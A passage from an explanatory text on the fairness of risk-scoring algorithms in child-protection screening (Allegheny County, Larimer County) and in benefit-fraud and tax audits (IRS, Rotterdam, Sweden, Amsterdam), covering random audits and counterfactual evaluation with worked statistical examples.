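Boston's workers also fix problems they notice while on other jobs, and log them in the 311 system. Whiter areas averaged 19 such records for sidewalks, compared with 16 in less white areas. A city that wants to inspect neglected streets before anyone complains should therefore plan the route in advance, because staff who choose where to go may add to the inequality. It should also keep a separate record of what they find. Early repairs leave less time for repeat reports, so the more problems the city fixes early, the less data it will have for estimating reporting rates from complaints.

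## Screening of child-protection calls

A child-protection investigator can do real harm by visiting a family without good reason or by staying away from one that needs a visit. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, hotlines record about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), and staff can't investigate them all. Since August 2016, the county has used a risk score called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them choose which to investigate. The county has also shared its data with outside researchers, including critics of the tool.

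### From a call to a removal

*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) describes the first steps. A teacher or relative calls the hotline. A call screener takes down the allegation, looks up the family in the county's records and considers the tool's score, which runs from 1 to 20. Screeners and their supervisors then either screen the call in, which means sending an investigator, or screen it out. They can screen out only less serious reports, mostly of neglect, because state law requires an investigation of alleged abuse or severe neglect.

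After an investigation, the county can open a case, and a judge can order the child's removal to foster care. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), investigators never see the score, so it can't directly influence their decisions. It still affects removals because it influences which reports are investigated, and a child whom nobody visits is unlikely to enter foster care.

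The tool scores each child, but the screener sees only the highest score in the household. Each score covers 5% of the children in the data used to develop the tool, so 15% of children score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were independent, the chance that at least one of three children would reach 18 is

$$1 - 0.85^3 \approx 39\%$$

Siblings' scores are usually similar, so the true figure is lower, but a large family is still more likely to get a high score than a small one.

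If the highest score is at least 18 and a child under 16 lives in the home, the screener sees a high-risk warning instead of a number, and the software defaults to an investigation. If no score is above 12 and every child is at least seven, the software defaults to screening out the call. Supervisors can override both defaults, and the county says they regularly do.

### What the score predicts

The first version combined two models. One predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. The other predicted whether someone would call about the child again within two years if staff screened out the first call. The screener saw whichever score was higher.

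| Version | Period of use | Outcome predicted | Main records used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2016 to November 2018 | Removal, or another call | Child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health, public benefits |
| 2 | After November 2018 | Removal only | Benefits and most behavioural-health records dropped; birth records and the current allegation added |
| 3 | In use by 2023 | Removal only | Includes behavioural-health diagnoses again |

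The tool's developers, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, explain in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) why they dropped the second model, which predicted calls. High scores could reflect a custody dispute with repeated calls about the same issue. Black children were also more over-represented among initial calls than at any later stage, so the model tended to give them higher scores.

Predicting only removals avoids treating another call as a sign of danger, but removal is still a proxy label for harm, because it records what investigators and judges did. A child wrongly left in a dangerous home counts as a safe case, and a high score for a child removed unnecessarily counts as a correct warning. Allegheny County's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* obscures this difference by describing the score as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years", whereas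 the department's 2024 review says it estimates the chance of a court-ordered removal.

According to *AI Mismatches* (2025), screeners focus on whether the child is safe now, while the tool predicts an outcome up to two years away. A screener who disagrees with the score may be right about the immediate danger even if the score correctly predicts foster care.

### How contact with the state becomes apparent risk

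A parent who gets drug treatment through a public programme leaves a record in the county's database, but one who pays for a private clinic does not. WITF's *computer program aimed at predicting child abuse debated* (2021) quotes the political scientist Virginia Eubanks making this point about drug treatment, counselling and financial support. Two families with the same problem can get different scores only because one needed public help.

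The most detailed study of these inputs is an audit that the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights organisation, carried out with help from HRDAG (2023). The auditors found people in the county's data who were identical on every input except whether the alleged perpetrator had used public behavioural-health services. Scores were up to three points higher where the alleged perpetrator had used them. An increase of that size can change the default decision to an investigation, for example by raising a score from 15 to 18.

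Benefits records have a similar effect. The first version included cash assistance and food stamps. The second dropped them because the data had changed, but it still used the poverty rate and whether Medicaid, public health insurance for low-income people, had paid for the child's birth.

Criminal-justice records carry over whatever errors there are in policing. The tool counts time in the county jail, and some inputs record whether a person was ever there, regardless of the charge or whether a court convicted them. ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* calculated how many of the households reported to the hotline between 2010 and 2014 had each kind of record:

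| Someone in the household had ever had contact with | Households with a Black member | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| Juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| County jail | 65% | 40% |
| Public benefits | 97% | 80% |

Earlier calls could also create a feedback loop. The second version counts calls about a child over the past 90, 365 and 548 days, whether or not investigators confirmed anything. If these counts raise the score, as one would expect, a call that staff screened out can make an investigation more likely next time, and only an investigation can lead to the removals that the model learns to predict. The model also has a selective-labels problem, because the developers trained it only on children whom staff had screened in, about 56% of the total.

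Some of these records probably do indicate danger. A parent's addiction can harm a child whoever pays for the treatment, and a score that left it out would miss a real source of risk. But it is hard to tell how much of the added measured risk comes from the addiction and how much from the family's visibility to the county.

When the auditors dropped the inputs that mark people permanently, the tool's AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. AUC is the chance that a child who was later removed from home has a higher score than one who was not, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The county could therefore drop these inputs with almost no loss of measured accuracy, but this would reduce racial disparity only slightly. For reports naming five or more people, the gap between Black and other households in the rate of recommended investigations fell from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points, presumably because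 the remaining inputs carry much of the same information.

Showing only the household's highest score also widened the gap. Under the current rule, the tool would have labelled 33% of Black households and 20% of others high risk. Black households also had higher average scores than other households of the same size, so family size doesn't explain the difference.

The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none when they published. The county's 2024 review of research defends the tool and calls several public concerns unjustified, but its reference list omits the audit. The review mainly argues that racial gaps shrank after the county introduced the tool.

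### Scores and hospital injuries

The developers knew that a model trained on removals might predict the agency's behaviour instead of harm to children. To check, they linked the scores to records from UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which treats most children in the county. This is close to a ground-truth audit, because the hospital's injury records don't depend on which families the county investigated.

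The table compares children in high-risk referrals with other referred children. Each number is an odds ratio, so 1 means no difference in the odds of a later hospital visit for that reason.

| Reason for visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide-related | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

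Children with high scores had more injuries, which is good evidence that the tool predicts more than the county's own decisions. But the link was weaker for Black children. The usual accuracy test, which measures how well scores predict removal from the home, showed a smaller racial difference, with an AUC of 0.74 for Black children and 0.77 for others.

Cancer was meant as a control, because abuse and neglect should not cause it. Vaithianathan and colleagues conclude that the scores had no strong correlation with cancer. That is fair for all children together, but for non-Black children the odds ratio was 1.68 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43), higher than for abusive injury. Childhood cancer is rare, so this may be chance. Alternatively, high-scoring families may have been more likely to use this hospital for any reason, which would also explain part of the link between the scores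 and injuries.

### Racial gaps before and after the tool

The county commissioned an independent evaluation from Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert of Stanford University and Lea Prince, who published reports in 2019 and 2023. Grimon and Mills (2025) write in *Better Together?* that the 2019 report found smaller racial disparities in the agency's interventions but less clear effects on children's welfare.

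The second report found that the share of scored referrals leading to an open case fell by 20%. But the share fell about as much for reports of abuse, which the county must investigate whatever the score, so something other than the tool may have caused both declines. It also found that the gap between Black and white children shrank by 32% for investigations, 92% for case openings and 100% for removals within 180 days.

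*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies the same question. Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool. The study compares the change in the racial gap among referrals the tool could affect with the change among referrals it could not, which helps separate the tool's effect from other changes at the county. In the 2023 draft cited in the county's review, the gap in investigation rates among the highest-risk referrals fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. Among investigated children, the gap in removal rates fell from 4.3 points to 1.2.

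The racial gap in investigation rates among families with the same score is an imperfect measure of fairness, because the score itself may be unfair. Suppose a Black family and a white family pose the same danger and would both score 15, but a record of juvenile probation raises the Black family's score to 18. If staff treat all families with the same score alike, there is no racial gap at any score, but the Black family is still more likely to be investigated than the white family.

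Without any adjustment for scores, the gap between Black and white children changed much less in the first two years, narrowing by less than one percentage point. In cases where staff had discretion, they investigated 50.5% of Black children and 42.7% of white children before the tool, and 50.2% and 43.1% afterwards. These figures cover the first version of the tool, while the county's graphs of the later improvement use data from July 2019 to December 2020, so both results could be right.

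### Staff who disagreed with the score

Those early figures come from Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022). *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* compared staff decisions with a hypothetical rule under which the county investigated every child the tool rated high risk. The rule would have selected 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 points. The gap for staff who used the tool was 7.1 points.

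The rule also results in more children being investigated overall, which could widen the gap by itself. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the gap was still 11.7 points in the smaller group that the tool flagged for mandatory investigation, about a quarter of all children. The ACLU reports that some screeners disregarded high scores when they thought a family's poverty was the main reason, which may be how they narrowed the gap.

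The same study shows that errors in the data can reverse a finding about accuracy. In the first analysis, the rule was 4.5 points more accurate than staff at predicting the tool's target outcomes. After the county sent corrected data, staff were 2 points more accurate. The racial result still held, but Stapleton and colleagues no longer claim that either the rule or the staff is more accurate.

For some time after the launch, a software fault made certain database queries return zeros, so some screeners saw incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later recalculated the scores the tool should have displayed (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020). They found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The screeners' decisions matched the correct scores, which they had not seen, more closely than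 the displayed scores.

Screeners could do this because they had the family's records in front of them and could see earlier cases that the tool had missed. This is reassuring about missing data but less so about bias, because the correct score here is only what the model would have produced from complete records. If those records exaggerate the danger in families who use public services, screeners who read them could make the same mistake. The result also suggests that staff already used much of the information in the score, which limits how much the tool can add.

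### A randomised trial in Colorado

To test whether such a tool protects children, Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in Larimer County, Colorado, from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five workers could see a score like Allegheny's for a random half of households, and the software hid it for the rest. A household that was reported again stayed in the same group.

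The Colorado score uses past records, but not the current allegation, to predict whether a child will be removed from home within two years. Workers could see the allegation and were free to make their own decisions, with no default decision for high scores. They looked up the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

The researchers measured harm with hospital records from the whole state. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 0.132 per child instead of 0.166 ($p = 0.068$). The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 43% fewer to 2% more. An index that combined injuries with five other signs of possible maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower ($p = 0.046$). The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them. All six were lower, though none was significant at the 5% level on its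 own. The trial is encouraging evidence that the tool reduced harm, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Surprisingly, the benefit seems to have come from workers choosing better among families with similar scores. Workers with the tool didn't investigate more families, or more of those with high scores. The children they screened out later came to less harm than those screened out by teams without the tool, and investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. Family structure and changes over time came up more often in meeting notes when a score was available. Grimon and Mills suggest that a quick summary of the family's history left workers more time to think about the new allegation.

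The results on race are based on only 170 Black children. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others. Teams with the tool investigated both groups at similar rates. Some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, so the exact figures are unreliable. The trial also had too few Black children to rule out an increase in harm among those whom workers no longer investigated.

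The tool also seemed to halve the gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income, but these changes were not statistically significant. Earlier drafts reported that the changes were highly significant when tested jointly, but the researchers later traced that result to an error in their use of a statistics program. The county's 2024 review still relies on the 2022 draft, and lists a 50% reduction in the racial gap in investigations and a 56% reduction in the gap in injuries without margins of error.

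### Where the tools stand in 2026

Allegheny County still describes its tool as in use. The county's 2024 review lists similar tools in Los Angeles County and in Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas counties in Colorado. According to the ACLU, agencies in at least 11 states were using predictive tools in child welfare as of 2021, and agencies in 26 states and the District of Columbia had considered them. Oregon dropped its tool in 2022, and Grimon and Mills cite the state as an example of states holding back because of concerns about bias.

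Staff may pay little attention to such a tool. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) uses transcripts of caseworkers' discussions to show that they ignored middling scores and noticed very high or low ones, but rarely changed their decisions to match. The caseworkers said they disagreed with the algorithm because it gave too much weight to the past and took no account of the context.

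Families have less opportunity to object. An Associated Press investigation found that families in Allegheny County and their lawyers aren't allowed to know the scores.

### The comparison with unaided screeners

Defenders of the tool say it should be compared with what screeners would do without it. Rittenhouse and colleagues call human decision-making the "relevant counterfactual". An ethical review for Allegheny County went further and argued that the county would face ethical problems if it did not use the most accurate method available.

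There is a strong argument that switching off the score would not remove the bias. Screeners had the same jail, benefits and child-welfare records before 2016, and the county required them to review whatever was relevant, but they did not have time to read it all. Different screeners also reached different decisions. In Larimer County, teams working without the score investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children.

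But the comparison depends on how success is measured. The county says that unaided screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and screened out a quarter of the highest-risk ones. Those risk levels appear to come from the tool's own scores. If so, the figures show only that screeners disagreed with the tool. The county also cites a California study in which 75% of the children an algorithm rated very high risk entered foster care, compared with 50% of those a manual checklist rated very high risk. That study judges both methods by foster-care entry, which is the outcome such algorithms are trained to predict. Stapleton and colleagues compare judging screeners this way to scoring players at a game "they are not actually playing".

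Even if the tool is better than unaided screening, it may be worse than a version the county could easily build. The county could keep the score and drop the permanent jail and probation inputs, which would lower AUC by about 0.002. It could also show each child's score instead of the household's highest.

The Colorado trial provides the best comparison with unaided screeners, because access to the score was randomized and outcomes came from hospital records. It supports giving workers a score as extra information, but not Allegheny's default of investigating families with high scores, which Larimer County did not have. Grimon and Mills estimated what requiring such investigations would have added there. Among children with the top score whom unaided teams screened out, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a rule might have helped. When teams could see the score,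 the figure was only 0.1, so a rule could have improved little. They also estimated that investigating strictly by score would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm to them.

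## Benefit-fraud and tax investigations tested by random audits

Tax and benefit agencies' records show fraud only among the people they investigate, just as Allegheny County learns what is happening in a home only if an investigator visits. An agency that investigates one claimant in 50 doesn't know whether the other 49 committed fraud. Checking a tax return or a benefit claim doesn't involve taking a child from their family, so some agencies also investigate people chosen at random. These random audits make it possible to compare the people an algorithm selects with everyone it could have selected.

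### Rotterdam's training data

From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers, sometimes with home visits. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its code, and the city accidentally disclosed the training data. The newsroom's investigation, published in 2023, shows how training on past cases can skew a model's scores.

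The city had chosen some of the people in the training data at random and others using earlier versions of the model. Others came from anonymous tips or from themed investigations, which might cover all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About 50% of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of those the city investigated at random.

Mixing these sources can create patterns in the data that don't exist among welfare recipients. Suppose men and women break the rules equally often, but investigators find a violation in 60% of cases that start with a tip and 30% of cases from themed investigations. If tips account for 80% of the women in the data and 20% of the men, the recorded violation rate is 54% for women and 36% for men. A model trained on these cases would rate women as 1.5 times as risky, purely because of how they came to the city's attention.

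The data also included only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative dataset of the same size would have had about 880. Yet age affected the score more than any other variable, and younger people got higher scores.

According to the city's own evaluation, the model was 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. If that means 50% more violations per investigation, about 32% of the people it selected had broken a rule.

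Lighthouse Reports tested the model by changing one group of facts about each person and keeping the rest the same. The model was about 2.2 times as likely to put people in the high-risk group when their Dutch was poor as when it was good. This doesn't establish that the model was wrong, because some groups may break the rules more often. The city had randomly selected cases that could help answer this, but it did not give the reporters the outcomes or tell them which cases were random.

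Rotterdam accepted the findings and said its own tests had suggested the same. The city had changed the model's variables four times before suspending the model in 2021, and it concluded that language was an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. The model's code included a check for over-represented groups, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

### How many random cases it takes

An agency can investigate a random sample of people to estimate the rate of detectable violations, then compare it with the rate among the people its algorithm selects. It can also estimate how many violations the algorithm misses and whether the violation rate differs between groups. This is similar to sending some patrols to places with low forecasts, except that the people investigated are chosen entirely at random.

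Comparing groups takes the most cases. If the true rates in two groups are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of random cases needed from each group is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the groups do not differ, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 3% and 5%, the calculation is

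$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0291 + 0.0475)}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}500$$

The agency would therefore have to investigate about 3,000 people to compare two groups, and about 2,880 of them would have done nothing wrong. If one group made up a tenth of claimants, a simple random sample would need 15,000 people to include 1,500 from that group. The agency can avoid this larger sample by drawing the same number from each group, but only if it knows which group each claimant belongs to.

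Larger differences are much cheaper to detect. Telling 20% from 30% takes about 290 cases per group.

### Who the IRS audits

The United States has an unusually large set of random audits. Each year the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, checks a random sample of returns almost line by line to estimate how much tax people fail to report. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) shows from these audits that the share of taxpayers who understate their tax rises steadily with income. Yet in the years before the paper, the IRS had audited the lowest earners as often as the highest.

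In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues used nearly 72,000 random audits, along with data on about 148 million returns for 2014 and the 780,000 ordinary audits that followed. The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, so they first had to estimate it.

They calculated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. Suppose 12% of the population is Black, which gives odds of 0.136 to 1. If a taxpayer's first name is five times as common among Black people as among others, the surname twice as common and the neighbourhood three times as common, the odds become $0.136 \times 5 \times 2 \times 3 \approx 4.1$ to 1, or a probability of about 80%. This assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

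The researchers then estimated the racial gap in audit rates in two ways. If $b_i$ is the probability that taxpayer $i$ is Black, and $Y_i$ is 1 if the IRS audited that taxpayer and 0 if not, the first estimate is

$$\hat{D}_p = \frac{\sum_i b_i Y_i}{\sum_i b_i} - \frac{\sum_i (1-b_i)\,Y_i}{\sum_i (1-b_i)}$$

The first estimate counts a taxpayer with an 80% probability of being Black as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one. It is too low if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than non-Black taxpayers with similar names and neighbourhoods, because the calculation blends the two groups. The second estimate fits a straight line to audit rates against the probability of being Black, then compares the line's values at 0% and 100%. It is too high if the names and neighbourhoods that suggest a taxpayer is Black are also associated with more audits for another reason, such as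 low income.

If both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates. The researchers tested the conditions by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, in which voters had stated their race, and found that both held.

The IRS audited Black taxpayers at an estimated 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. On the lower estimate, the audit rates were 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others.

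Most of the gap in audit rates between Black taxpayers and others came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment for workers on low and moderate incomes. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim it, and the IRS audits claimants more than most taxpayers, but these two facts explained only about a fifth of the gap. Among claimants, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black taxpayers and 1.04% of others. An automated system that did not use race selected most of these returns.

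### Why underreporting did not explain the gap

The IRS might have audited Black claimants more often because they underreported more tax. Ordinary audits can't test this explanation, because the IRS chose whom to audit partly on suspicion. The random audits show how common each level of underreporting is in each group.

For a group $j$ and a level of underreporting $k$, the audit rate is

$$P(\text{audit} \mid j, k) = \frac{P(k \mid \text{audit}, j)\;P(\text{audit} \mid j)}{P(k \mid j)}$$

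Suppose the IRS audits 3% of a group and finds that 20% of those audited underreported by a certain amount. Random audits show that 10% of the whole group did so. The IRS therefore audits $0.2 \times 3\% / 0.1 = 6\%$ of the people in the group who underreported by that amount. Elzayn and colleagues did this calculation for different levels of underreporting and found that the IRS audited Black claimants more often than others at every level.

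They then treated the randomly audited claimants as the whole population and tested different rules for choosing 1.45% of them, the actual audit rate. Two of the rules used amounts that the IRS could know only after an audit, to show what perfect prediction would do.

| Rule for choosing EITC claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual audits, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
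| Largest wrongly claimed credits, if known | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest wrongly claimed credits, as predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest total underreporting, if known | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest total underreporting, as predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The direction of the racial gap in audits depends on what the model is trained to predict. Wrongly claimed credits often involve a child who doesn't meet the rules, and random audits found such errors on 26.6% of Black claimants' returns and 16.3% of others'. Lower marriage rates may contribute, since someone who helps support an unmarried partner's child can't claim that child. The largest total underreporting usually comes from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and these people are disproportionately non-Black.

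The target explains only part of the gap. Even with perfect knowledge of wrongly claimed credits, the gap would have been 1.08 percentage points, compared with an actual gap of 1.96. With predictions instead, the gap was 1.75 points, so prediction errors probably account for much of the rest. Gaps in birth records may cause some of these errors. The IRS uses the records to check who a child's parents are, and the father's details were missing more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

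The IRS keeps its selection formula secret, so the researchers used their own model as a stand-in. The model used similar data and produced a similar gap, which makes the explanation convincing but not certain. The relevant part of the 72,000-return sample is also small. If EITC claimants made up about 19% of the sample, as they do of all taxpayers, the top 1.45% of them would be only about 200 returns.

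Changing the target would also be expensive. An audit of an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370 in staff time, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. The new target would raise the share of audits that involve such business returns from 3% to 93%, and the average cost of an audit from about $33 to $345. The average amount found would rise by much more than the cost, from about $6,000 to $10,200. But with a fixed budget the IRS could do only about a tenth as many audits, and the cheaper audits yield more per dollar spent. Elzayn and colleagues report that the racial pattern was largely the same when they took costs into account.

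### What the IRS changed

In a letter to the Senate Finance Committee, the IRS (2023) accepted the general findings, which its own research had confirmed. It promised far fewer mail audits of the EITC and similar credits, and said it had already changed how its risk scores used information about where children live. Treasury's Audit Disparities Subcommittee (2024) still listed selection bias among the root causes of the gap.

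TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the tax agency's inspector general, found that the division that handles most of these audits started 86,521 on EITC claimants in fiscal year 2024, down from 183,607 the year before. The IRS also introduced a new scoring model and designed two machine-learning pilots. One, which began in August 2024, looks for overstated business expenses, in line with the study's results. The other, planned for fiscal year 2025, checks eligibility for credits.

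Cutting audits shrinks the racial gap without necessarily making selection fairer. If the 53% cut applied equally to everyone, the 2014 audit rates would fall from 3.00% to 1.41% for Black claimants and from 1.04% to 0.49% for other claimants. The gap would be less than half as large, but the IRS would still audit Black claimants 2.9 times as often as others. TIGTA found that the IRS had set no measurable goals for reducing the disparity and was waiting for most audits to close before reporting results. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

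Job cuts have since reduced tax enforcement overall. The IRS opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in 2024, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. A fall in the number of Black taxpayers audited would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of the new scoring model.

### Sweden's parental benefit

Sweden pays parents who stay home from work with a sick child, and its Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to choose which claims to investigate. The agency refused to give reporters data on the model, but its supervisory body released the data behind a critical report from 2018. The data covered 6,129 investigations from 2017, of which the agency had selected 5,082 with the model and 1,047 at random.

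Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* used the random cases to estimate how often each group made mistakes. The table compares groups using several of its tests. The last column compares how often the model was right about the people it selected from each group, and a number below 1 means it was right less often for the first group.

| Groups compared | Chance of selection | Chance of selection with no mistake | Share of selected people with a mistake |
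|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 0.93 times |
| Foreign and Swedish background | 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.20 times |
| No degree and degree | 3.3 times | 3 times | 1.19 times |
| Below and above median income | 3.0 times | 3 times | 1.09 times |

The evidence of unfairness is strongest for women. In the random sample, women were no more likely than men to have made a mistake, and among applicants the model selected, they were slightly less likely. The random sample had only about 460 men and 590 women, so if a fifth of applicants made mistakes, it could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points. But it would probably have detected a gap as large as the one in selection rates.

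The other comparisons are harder to interpret. The model selected people with a foreign background far more often, but those selections were also correct more often. Lighthouse Reports points out that people with a foreign background made up a larger share of the people selected than of the mistakes in the random sample. However, the model selected only about one applicant in 200, and the riskiest applicants may differ from applicants who make mistakes in general, as they did among American taxpayers. A random sample of 1,047 would include only about five people from the riskiest half per cent, far too few to show whether they differ.

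The agency had rejected the 2018 report and later designed its own fairness test. A group fails the first step if its share of the selected cases is at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or if the two shares differ by more than 30 percentage points. Men made up 44% of the random sample, so they could make up just over 22% of the selected cases and still pass. The agency could then investigate about three and a half times as many women as men. When Lighthouse Reports ran the 2017 data through the test, only people with higher education failed the first step, and every group passed the second.

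The agency did not dispute this analysis. It replied that being selected for investigation was not a disadvantage because a human investigator made the final decision, and that its models were more accurate than random selection. The first argument is weak because an innocent parent has to go through the investigation before the investigator decides. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model* reports that the agency stopped using the model after Sweden's data protection authority intervened in 2025.

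### Amsterdam's pilot

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model that scored new welfare applications. When a reporter asked for its code in 2023, the city handed over everything at once. According to Lighthouse Reports, officials were confident they had built a fair system.

The City of Amsterdam says in the Dutch government's register of algorithms that Smart Check used 15 data points and learned from historical data which applications had required further investigation. Whether an application required investigation is a proxy label, because it depends partly on what staff thought worth investigating. Past investigations are also not a random sample of applicants.

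Early tests showed bias, so the city reweighted the training data. A common method gives some past cases more weight than others so that every group has the same rate of violations. Suppose 60 of the 200 Dutch citizens in the data had a violation, as did 50 of the 100 foreigners. The rates are 30% and 50%, and the overall rate is 36.7%. Counting each Dutch citizen with a violation as 1.22 cases and each foreigner with one as 0.73, with matching changes for people without violations, gives both groups a rate of 36.7%.

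This removes a difference from the old data whether or not the difference was real, and adds no information about people nobody investigated. New applicants may also differ from those in the old cases. In a pilot with real applications, some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Officials found the system "still not fair and effective", according to a 2025 joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, republished by the Pulitzer Center. The pilot was worth running because it revealed problems that tests on historical data had missed.

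### Dutch student grants and British benefits

The Dutch education agency, DUO, used a risk profile to find students who falsely claimed the higher grant for living away from home. The profile scored students on age, type of education and distance from their parents' address. Dutch journalists reported in 2023 that DUO disproportionately checked students with a migration background, and the government apologised in 2024 for indirect discrimination. DUO would need results from random checks to tell whether students with a migration background broke the rules more often.

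Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to flag suspicious requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that the department's fairness analysis had found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, relationship status and nationality. The department said it was reasonable and proportionate to keep using the model because staff make the final decision. It redacted the details of the disparities, so outsiders could not check them against random cases.

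### What a random audit can get wrong

Random audits burden people who have done nothing wrong. The IRS usually holds back a refund until an audit is over, and in Rotterdam investigators reportedly searched laundry and counted toothbrushes. Agencies can limit the harm by paying people as normal during a random check and by using audits they already need for other purposes. For example, US law requires federal agencies to measure improper payments, so the IRS has to audit some EITC returns at random.

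Choosing cases at random also does not change how investigators judge them. In a sample covering roughly 30% of mail audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit from 2008 to 2015, just over three quarters of claimants lost the credit because the audit letter never arrived, they did not reply or their reply was insufficient. The US Government Accountability Office's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) found that the IRS counted audits without an adequate response as successful and used past results to plan new ones. IRS research had found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply.

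The same problem could distort a random audit. Suppose 10% of people in each of two groups have broken a rule and investigators find all of them. Among the innocent, 5% of one group and 15% of the other fail to answer the agency's letter, and the agency counts them as violators too. The measured violation rates would be 14.5% and 23.5%, although the true rates are equal. GAO recommended calculating results with and without the cases where people didn't respond, which would expose such a difference. As of January 2025, the IRS had agreed to do this but had not finished. An agency could also have a second investigator review some of the files without knowing the first decision or the person's background.

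An audit can find a mistake without showing that anyone meant to cheat. In Rotterdam's training data, deliberate and accidental violations had the same label. In Sweden, caseworkers checked a random sample of parental benefit claims and found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of them. The agency then classed every claim with two or more wrong days as fraud, although nobody had investigated the parents' intentions. Almost a quarter of the claims with mistakes counted as fraud under this rule. With a threshold of four days, the figure would have been just over 6%.

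The agency used this method to estimate that fraud in the scheme costs 800 million kronor (€69 million) a year. It refused to explain the two-day threshold because this might help fraudsters. Its investigators looked into 5,520 suspected frauds in 2022 and referred 1,686 to the police. The next year, prosecutors reported outcomes in 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains. Courts require strong proof of intent, so some of the other parents may also have cheated, but there is no way to tell how many from the random sample.

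## Counterfactual evaluation when outcomes are known only for some cases

Many agencies can't run a random audit. A court won't release dangerous defendants at random, and a child-protection office won't ignore serious reports to see what happens. These agencies can instead use past decisions to estimate how an algorithm would have performed if staff had decided differently. This counterfactual evaluation costs less than an audit, but every version needs an assumption about the cases whose outcomes are missing.

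### Two possible outcomes for every case

Statisticians describe the problem with potential outcomes. For a family referred to a child-protection office, let $Y^1$ be what would happen if staff investigated and $Y^0$ what would happen if they didn't. With $T=1$ for an investigation and $T=0$ otherwise, the outcome that actually occurs is

$$Y = T\,Y^1 + (1-T)\,Y^0$$

Nobody observes the same case's outcome under both the decision made and the alternative. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes this difficulty to the data coming from the same decision system that the agency wants to improve.

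Suppose an office receives 1,000 referrals, investigates 400 and wants to know how well a model identifies children in danger. Only an investigation can establish whether a child is in danger, so the office has no outcomes for the other 600. The table fills in those outcomes with invented numbers.

| | Investigated | Not investigated | All referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
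| Flagged by the model | 160 | 90 | 250 |
| In danger | 120 | 60 | 180 |
| In danger and flagged | 96 | 15 | 111 |
| Share of dangerous cases flagged | 80% | 25% | 62% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 17% | 44% |

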